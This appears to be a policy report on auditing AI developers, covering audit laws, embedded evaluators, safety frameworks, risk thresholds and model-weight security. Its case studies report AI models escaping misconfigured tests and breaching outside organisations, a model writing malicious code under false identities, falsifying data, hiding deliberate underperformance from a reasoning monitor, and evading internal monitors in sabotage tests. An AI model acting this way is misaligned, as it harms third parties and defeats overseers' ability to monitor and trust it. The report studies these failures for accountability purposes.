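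An auditor can also draw the wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about the part they examined. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens. The auditor may check the flagship product and miss a riskier internal model. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for example when software lets a model chain many actions. Finally, a company may protect its public product well but its model weights badly. An audit limited to OpenAI's released products in June 2026 would have missed the internal models that broke into Hugging Face a month later.

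Assessors should read the scope of an audit before its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 pilot review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models among the first AAL-1 audits. METR noted that the public report already contained much of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a later Anthropic report that relies substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites and a survey of how staff use the models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public version. An assessor can therefore cite METR on the claims it assessed, but not on whether the public version omitted too much.

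### When evidence is missing

The assessor should record each requirement as "met", "not met" or "not shown". A finding of "met" or "not met" needs evidence. The table applies this to ten requirements for an invented developer.

| Requirement | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The framework is on its website | Met |
| Publish a system card by release day | An archived copy has that day's date | Met |
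| Publish a yearly review of the framework | The latest review is four months old | Met |
| Let outsiders test for biological risks before release | The testers published their own report | Met |
| Justify framework changes within 30 days | The justification appeared after 52 days | Not met |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | A state record shows a report after 21 days | Not met |
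| Restrict access to model weights | Only a company statement | Not shown |
| Repeat safety tests on the final version of the model | The system card doesn't identify the version tested | Not shown |
| Update staff monthly on concerns they raise | The company refused to show its log | Not shown |
| Have a named executive approve each release | The company left the survey question blank | Not shown |

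The developer met four of the ten requirements, failed two and left four unproven. Its compliance rate is 40% if it failed all four unproven requirements and 80% if it met them all. The honest result is "between 40% and 80%", because nothing in the evidence makes the midpoint of 60% more likely than the other possible values.

Dropping the unproven requirements and reporting 4 out of 6, or 67%, assumes that the developer did as well on hidden duties as on visible ones. That assumption is doubtful because three of its four successes are duties to publish something, which outsiders can check easily and a company therefore has the most reason to get right. It has less of that incentive when guarding its model weights, which outsiders can't easily check.

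Better evidence narrows the range of possible compliance. If an auditor with internal access examines three of the four unproven requirements and finds that the developer met two and failed one, the totals become six met, three not met and one not shown. Compliance then lies between 60% and 70%.

Counting "not shown" as "met" would reward secrecy, while counting it as "not met" would accuse companies of failures that nobody has found. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors, like those in other fields, draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. That is fair when an auditor has asked for a specific record and offered to protect it, but an outsider who emailed a questionnaire has much weaker grounds for such an inference. In both cases, the assessor should keep the finding as "not shown" and note whether nobody asked, the company refused, or the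 evidence was inconclusive.

### The first audit laws

Some American states have begun to regulate this kind of auditing. In Illinois, SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The law also has rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and publication of the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has only asked a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license auditors.

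California has regulated auditors without requiring developers to hire one. According to an article on Mondaq, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law must register with the state from 1 January 2029. Registered auditors can't take a job where a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they can't evaluate their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit, such as an engineer who ran the safety tests under review. These rules still let developers choose and pay their auditors.

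SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. Developers have a legal incentive to use them, because if someone sues over harm caused by a model, the company's having had such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Nobody knows yet how much weight courts will give the audit. If they give it a lot, companies may look for the most lenient auditor that qualifies.

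Newsom then brought the deadlines forward. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, requires the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and the auditor registry to open by 1 December 2027. It also asks for advice by 16 November 2026 on whether to place verifiers permanently inside large developers and have them check safety frameworks and risk assessments.

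The resulting report recommended compulsory standards and licensed verifiers who would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would be able to revoke auditors' licences and should consider assigning auditors to companies itself. These proposals need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). As of December 2026, the Illinois law does not yet require any developer to undergo an audit, and California's registry may not open for another year.

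### Evaluators inside the companies

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, voluntarily pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and can follow a model's development instead of testing only the finished product.

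Anthropic's most extensive arrangement is with METR. On 15 October the company announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as exceptions. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing the withheld information.

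Anthropic's embedded evaluators fall into three tiers. METR is in the top tier and can publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators in the middle tier can too, but they get less information. Those in the bottom tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the bottom tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. An assessor who reads that an "embedded evaluator" found no problem should check the evaluator's tier, because one in the bottom tier might have found a problem and not been free to publish it.

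Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison is generous, because banks don't choose their inspectors and a company that volunteers for oversight can usually end it. METR's access goes well beyond AAL-1 but falls short of AAL-3, which requires full access to all models and authority to examine any system.

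Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator raises more doubts. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet.

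OpenAI was further behind in October, when it said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But evaluators learn a lot from conversations with staff. If staff are afraid to talk to them, even with whistleblower protection, giving evaluators an office inside the company is much less useful.

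### Objections to relying on audits

Audit findings may be less reliable when the audited company pays for them, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the company, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. There are so few frontier developers that a firm auditing only them could exceed those limits even with five clients, since each would provide 20% of its fees if they all paid the same amount. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, but at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

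Changing who pays evaluators wouldn't make them fully independent, because they also depend on developers for access. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. If the state assigned auditors, as California's advisers suggest considering, a developer could no longer replace a critical auditor the next year, but it would still have to be required to give the assigned auditor access.

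Auditors also have no agreed test methods. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI is universally accepted or sufficiently detailed. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same model and reach different verdicts, and a company could hire the one with the more lenient test. The law often doesn't help, because an audit of whether a developer follows its own framework doesn't test whether the framework is adequate.

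California's advisers want the state to set baseline standards, which would make audits easier to compare. But developers soon start optimizing for a fixed test, and AI changes faster than most standards do. The paper proposes keeping the goals of an audit stable, letting auditors change their methods, and preventing developers from training on the test questions. This seems sensible, though giving auditors more freedom makes their results harder to compare.

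People may also mistake a pass for proof of safety. An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. In a press release, this may become "independent audit finds model safe". Financial auditors have the same problem because the public expects them to rule out fraud. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, exclusions and assurance level, and to expire automatically when the company makes a material change to the system.

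Audits are still useful, because even a friendly auditor with a short deadline can catch things the company missed. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which developers then addressed before release.

The paper's most ambitious remedy is a board to oversee auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The AI version would be a nonprofit that sets standards, subject to government approval, and inspects completed audits. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the results match. Auditors who did poor work could lose their accreditation or be fined. Many of the board's members would come from outside both AI and auditing to keep it independent of the industry.

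Such a board needs legislation, probably in several countries, which could take years. Until then the paper relies on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, which works poorly on a developer that doesn't depend on them. California's proposal to license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise would do part of the board's job sooner, if the legislature passes it.

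## Assessing safety

Before releasing a model, a careful developer takes five steps. It identifies how the model could cause serious harm, tests whether the model is capable of it, compares the results with a threshold, adds the safeguards the threshold requires, and has somebody decide whether to accept the remaining risk. An assessor should check the steps in the same order, because a mistake in an early step makes the later ones unreliable. A developer that never thought of a risk won't have tested for it, however good its safeguards against other risks are.

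### The five steps

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk qualifies for tracking if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Capabilities that OpenAI can't yet measure rigorously, or that cause harm only indirectly, go into separate "research categories" with looser rules. The looser rules are understandable, since nobody can set a useful threshold for something they can't measure, but they cover some of the least understood risks.

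Model capabilities are hard to measure because a failed test may only show that the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. OpenAI promises to test versions that almost never refuse a request, with the best tools available, and to treat the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. An assessor should check which version the company tested and whether anyone outside the company repeated the tests.

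A developer should set its risk thresholds before it tests a model, because otherwise it can adjust them to suit the results. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" significantly increases an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" creates a new kind of danger and also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

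For each way harm could happen, the framework requires OpenAI to choose a safeguard, a method of measuring how well it works, and how effective the safeguard must be. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, then judges whether the risk that remains is low enough and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. The advisory group can object to a release but can't stop it, so an assessor who wants to know who accepted the risk has to look for a decision by the leadership.

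### What twelve companies promise

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, has examined how much of this chain companies commit to in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 weighted criteria to score the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 judgments so that others can check them.

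The criteria come from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. That paper adapted risk management from aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI. Its central idea is that a company should state the largest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and show that its controls keep the risk below that level.

Of the twelve companies' frameworks, Anthropic's scored highest with 34% and Cohere's lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on every criterion. That is higher than any company's actual score because different companies do best on different criteria.

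| Part of the framework | Steps it covers | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Naming the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Measurement and thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy arrangements that other industries have used for decades, but few have done so. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. In measurement and thresholds, by contrast, even the combined best practice reaches only 39%, perhaps partly because nobody has yet worked out how to do this well for AI.

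Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has listed yet. Most also qualify their commitments to serious steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who could veto a release. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but such loose wording makes a violation difficult to prove.

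These scores measure what companies write, so a company that tests thoroughly but documents little would score badly, and a company could score well by copying its rivals' best sentences without changing its conduct. The study scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and many of the scores required subjective judgment. A score of 18% therefore doesn't measure how safe a company is relative to an airline. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and note that the aviation and nuclear power industries learned much of what they know from accidents, which is a poor way to learn about harms that may be irreversible.

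### Putting a number on tolerated risk

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they tolerate. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. OpenAI defines severe harm fairly precisely, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it gives no probability for such harm. Its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so two people could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether the framework allows its release.

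A quantitative threshold might instead require that the chance of severe harm from the model stay below 1 in 1,000 per year. Nobody can observe that chance directly either, but a developer can work backwards from it to something testable. Suppose that 40 capable groups a year try to use the model for a catastrophic cyberattack, and that an attempt has a 5% chance of causing severe harm if the safeguards don't stop it. (All these numbers are invented.) As long as the result is small, the yearly risk is roughly:

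attempts × safeguard failure rate × chance of harm when the safeguards fail

If there are 40 attempts and each safeguard failure has a 5% chance of causing harm, the expected number of harmful incidents is twice the failure rate. To keep that number below 0.001, the safeguards must fail in fewer than 1 of every 2,000 attempts.

| Serious attempts per year | Chance of harm when safeguards fail | Highest acceptable failure rate |
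|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 40 | 25% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 400 | 5% | 1 in 20,000 |

If a new model's greater capabilities raise the chance of harm from 5% to 25%, its safeguards must be five times as reliable to keep risk within the same tolerance. Stelling and colleagues want frameworks to pair thresholds in this way, so that when a measure of the danger reaches one level, a measure of the safeguards must reach another. If the developer can't reach that safeguard level, the framework should commit them to pausing.

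A developer would have to run about 6,000 independent attacks without a single failure to be 95% confident that its safeguards fail less than once in 2,000 attacks. The test attacks also have to resemble real ones, which is difficult because real attackers adapt. Even then, the failure rate can rise suddenly if somebody publishes a way around the safeguards, since any attacker can use it until the developer fixes the problem.

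The inputs are guesses. Nobody knows whether 40 groups will try or 400, and the required failure rate changes tenfold between the two. A developer could choose convenient guesses and present the result as science. But critics can challenge a published figure of 40 attempts with evidence about how many such groups exist, which they can't do with a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". A developer that is unsure by a factor of ten can also leave a safety margin by designing for 400 attempts.

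### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, was the first model the company placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. The threshold is qualitative, and OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

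OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the company's evidence two days before the release. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the benchmark might have been contaminated, for example by material the model saw in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that hadn't been public. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox (the barrier meant to contain malicious web pages) and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

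OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is Critical is fairly credible even without outside confirmation, because it brought the company delays and extra duties. A finding that a model falls below a threshold needs more checking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also rates the model below High in AI self-improvement, which spares the company further duties. That rating assumes that Astra did its best in the tests. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of low capability, though this doesn't show that Astra held back in the self-improvement tests.

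The next table compares what the framework demanded at the Critical level with what OpenAI said it had done.

| Framework at the Critical level | OpenAI's account | Evidence from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that fell short of stricter controls and continued work that met them | None cited on which work continued, or on whether a Critical standard existed in writing |
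| Sufficiently minimise the risk during development | Isolated test environments, encrypted weights, and monitoring whenever Astra uses tools | None cited on whether these controls worked as described |
| Sufficiently minimise misuse after release | Trained refusals, automated filters, and limited access to the strongest cyber functions | OpenAI reports external jailbreak testing, but the headline refusal rate is its own |
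| Sufficiently minimise harm from the model acting on its own | Alignment training, plus monitors that can stop a task | Two outside groups tested the model's behaviour, with mixed results |
| Leadership decides on the advisory group's recommendation | "We believe" the safeguards are sufficient | None cited on who approved the release or what the advisory group recommended |

### Whether OpenAI halted development

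The demand to halt is the firmest in the table, and OpenAI's conduct is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stronger security requirements and continued other work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, confirmed that some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements, while a significant number of workloads remained paused. The company had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It held its largest planned run until 28 August, four days before it formally declared Astra Critical.

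OpenAI has two arguable defences. First, the duty to halt might apply only after a formal finding, which came on 1 September, when the new controls were already in place. But the framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, so waiting for the formal finding would defeat much of the purpose. Second, the controls OpenAI imposed in August might be the "Critical standard" that the framework called for, which would have ended the duty to halt. But the August posts describe strict controls without identifying them as that standard. An assessor should record "not shown" and ask for a dated copy of the standard.

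OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress, and on 1 September the company judged Astra by the same definition of Critical as in the 2025 version. Even if no update came in time, this isn't a clear breach, because OpenAI had only stated an expectation. But the timing suggests that the model arrived before the company's rules were ready for it.

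### Whether the safeguards were enough

For misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model into helping), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse 8.5%. To meet the invented tolerance above of 1 failure in 2,000, the remaining safeguards would have to stop all but about 1 in 170 of those requests. They might, since OpenAI adds automated filters and monitors risky accounts. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, which is some evidence that it set them strictly. But OpenAI never published a tolerated failure rate, so an assessor can't say whether the refusals and other safeguards together are enough.

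The risk of Astra attacking something on its own initiative is harder to judge. OpenAI gave Astra extremely difficult hacking exercises and placed a tempting target nearby that it wasn't supposed to attack. Astra never attacked the target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in over half of the tests at its highest reasoning setting.

The UK government's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from a different test. It placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra acted outside the limits of the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. In some runs it wrote malicious code for other people's software projects and invented false identities to get the code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it broke the limits in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered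 that the exercise might be a simulation, and the institute couldn't tell how far this affected its behaviour, so the test doesn't prove that Astra would do the same to real targets. Still, the result shows why a perfect score on one test isn't enough to establish that a model is safe. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its own result was limited evidence about other settings.

Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in about half of the samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way, because it had so little time and Astra showed so much awareness of being tested.

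OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and found 34 serious violations, such as using a password without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. To estimate the remaining risk, an assessor needs the number of uses as well as the rate, as in the calculation with 40 attempts. At Astra's rate of 0.063%, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 such violations, though most would be far less serious than a catastrophic cyberattack. OpenAI cautions that its internal tasks differ from what customers do.

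Monitoring is supposed to catch what training doesn't prevent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) admits that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor because it can control its written reasoning better and reveals less in it. In one test, Astra wrote much less reasoning when merely told that a monitor was reading it. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack in that test, but in other tests Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage. OpenAI responds that the model's good behaviour is the main protection and monitoring an additional one. But when a model has both the ability and the tendency to undermine safeguards, OpenAI's framework requires the case for those safeguards to hold up against that behaviour. Astra clearly has some of that ability, while the evidence on its tendency is mixed. OpenAI's published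 results don't show how much evasion the company decided to tolerate.

*Path to Astra* does not identify who at OpenAI made that decision, and it reports no vote and no recommendation from the advisory group. It gives only the company's belief that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, so the final step is "not shown".

### Whether anyone understands the risks well enough

A more basic objection is that following the chain perfectly wouldn't be enough. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that developers behave as if they understood their systems far better than anyone does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, published the essay, but the views are the authors' and not those of the whole institute.

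They compare frontier development to walking through a minefield. A framework should help a developer avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for those it can't detect. Most frameworks, they argue, try to avoid detectable dangers but largely ignore undetectable ones. A company lists the disasters it can imagine, tests for each, and concludes that its model is safe if it finds no warning signs. But the list may be incomplete, the tests may miss a capability, and a sufficiently advanced model may hide what it can do. None of the five frameworks they examined had a process for estimating the probability of these errors or the total risk left after safeguards.

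Collman and colleagues want numerical risk estimates even when they are guesses, and point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure along with the level of risk that would make it stop. They expect that honest estimates would show the risk of continuing to be unacceptable, which is consistent with their belief that anyone who builds artificial superintelligence today would most likely cause a disaster. A reader can reject that forecast and still accept their criticism of the frameworks.

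The essay assessed OpenAI's 2023 framework, and the 2025 version addresses some of its criticisms. OpenAI now treats test results as a lower bound and requires cautious estimates for models that may be performing below their ability. It still has no figure for total risk, and its advisory group may conclude that a capability is absent when automated test results stay below their thresholds.

A defender of frameworks can reply that thresholds can change what a company does even without a complete theory of AI. After the finding of 7 August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools because, it said, the model might be Critical. It estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also limited who could use Astra's strongest hacking abilities. A company with no threshold would have had less reason to take these steps,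 and outsiders would have had no standard to hold it to.

The reply is correct but incomplete, and the pauses are weaker evidence than they appear. OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face break-in at the same time, and it attributed the two-week training pause to that incident. The threshold changed how OpenAI released Astra, but the release still came less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI itself judged that the release could go ahead, although it had written the threshold, had run most of the tests and stood to profit.

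The break-in also supports the objection. OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved, and the company had never rated an earlier model Critical, so the models that attacked Hugging Face were below the level at which its framework requires the strictest safeguards during development. At the time, OpenAI wasn't monitoring all of its training and testing runs that used tools, because it had concentrated on the ones it considered most dangerous.

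## Assessing security

A developer must keep outsiders and its own staff from stealing or altering its model weights, and keep the models it is testing or using internally out of systems they have no authority to enter. These two security duties need separate findings, because a company with a well-guarded data centre can still leave a test connected to the internet by mistake.

Security is the hardest of the four categories to assess from outside. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators but doesn't assess how well they protect their model weights. The institute says it can't because companies rarely disclose the information.

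### RAND's five security levels

Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the developer can't get the copy back or control how anyone uses it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The report also gives assessors a way to describe how well a developer protects its weights.

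The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. They estimated which attackers could carry out each one, then defined five security levels (SLs) by the strongest attacker that a system at each level would probably stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

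| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
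| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters a lot for an AI company because SL2 doesn't account for insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. An assessor should also look for the weakest point, not the average. If a developer guards its main copy of the weights well but leaves another on a poorly protected research server, a thief will take the copy on the server.

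Even a high level doesn't mean that theft is unlikely over a whole year. RAND estimates what attackers can do in a single operation, and notes that the total risk grows with the number of attempts. Suppose a developer's defences stop 95% of operations by a certain kind of attacker, and there are 20 such operations in a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

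RAND says its lists of measures are guidance, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. When a developer says it has reached SL4, an assessor should ask which measures it has in place, because experts disagree about what that level requires.

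In 2024 RAND considered SL5, the top security level, impossible to achieve. Researchers have since worked on parts of the problem. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility that developers could build today, with proven technologies, to run models. Its limited connectivity and fixed software make it better suited to national security work than to running a public chatbot. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to turn SL5 into a standard for AI data centres.

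### What the levels leave out

The levels cover only theft, which is half of the first duty. RAND deliberately leaves out attacks that alter a model, such as corrupting its training data. Some of the measures would still help, since an employee who can't access the weights can't change them. But a developer could reach SL4 without showing that it would notice tampering with its training data, so an assessor should check that separately.

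A developer can also lose much of a model's value without anyone stealing its weights. In September 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of training their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba. At the peak, over 3,500 accounts that Anthropic described as fraudulent generated nearly three million exchanges a day. These are one company's allegations about its competitors. RAND includes distillation among its 38 kinds of attack, but defending against it differs from protecting stored weights because the copying happens through the service that the developer sells. An assessor should ask how the company detects such accounts as well as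 who can access the weights.

The techniques that make models better are even harder to protect, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to these techniques, with 44 kinds of attack and another five levels.

### What developers promise

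METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 11 of 12 companies' policies cover the security of model weights. But if a policy doesn't name the attackers it should stop, nobody can test whether the protection is enough. The EU Code of Practice requires its signatories to define which attackers their security is for and then put suitable measures in place, including protection for unreleased weights and against insiders.

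The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with the 2025 frameworks of four competitors, as the Future of Life Institute summarised them.

| Developer | What the framework says about security | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The company will maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections | Which RAND level they correspond to |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Refers to levels generally in line with RAND's SL2, SL3 and SL4 | The specific measures, which the company expects to change |
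| OpenAI, April 2025 | Gives examples of security controls | Which of them the company must use |
| Meta, July 2025 | Measures will depend on the risks, the model's capabilities and the release plan | Any fixed set of measures |
| xAI, August 2025 | Describes safeguards in general terms | How the safeguards relate to the company's risk thresholds |

The institute found no published framework at all for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud when it made this comparison.

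Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" in a column of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. The recommendation covers models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons and models that could automate AI research. For the biological case, Anthropic itself promises protection at least as strong as ASL-3, its name for a package of safeguards it already uses. An assessor who recorded SL4 as a requirement would be holding Anthropic to a commitment it hasn't made.

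GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's reason is the same one it gave for dropping its commitment to pause, which is that a careful company acting alone could fall behind. For security this is partly convincing. SL4 is expensive and slows researchers down, and a foreign intelligence service that finds one company's model too well guarded can steal a similar one from a competitor. The argument fails when a company's model is clearly ahead, because there is no similar model to steal. Anthropic does promise some work beyond ASL-3. It plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including insiders, and it said in April 2026 that it had launched its "moonshot" security research projects.

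These are all company statements, which can't support a finding beyond "not shown". Outsiders have publicly checked only small parts of them. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents, described earlier, tested a control that matters mainly for the second duty. In October a start-up broke into some of Anthropic's business systems. Neither shows whether an attacker at a given RAND level could steal the weights. The comparison of the other four companies covers their promises and includes no test results.

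### Models that entered other organisations

RAND's levels describe people trying to reach a model, so they don't help with the second duty, which concerns a model reaching outside systems. For this duty, an assessor should find out whether the developer isolated the test, specified which systems the model could access, and monitored what it did. If the model got out, the assessor also needs to know when that happened, when the developer noticed, and when the developer told the people affected.

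Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The breaches occurred in misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had looked for such cases after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, according to Zimmermann (2026) in *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*.

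Anthropic failed in the second duty here. Setting up the test correctly was the company's job, so the misconfiguration counts against it even if a model believed it was doing the assigned exercise. The models' willingness to carry out the attacks may deserve a separate finding under safety. Because the incidents involved models getting out, they provide no evidence about the first duty, which is to keep thieves out.

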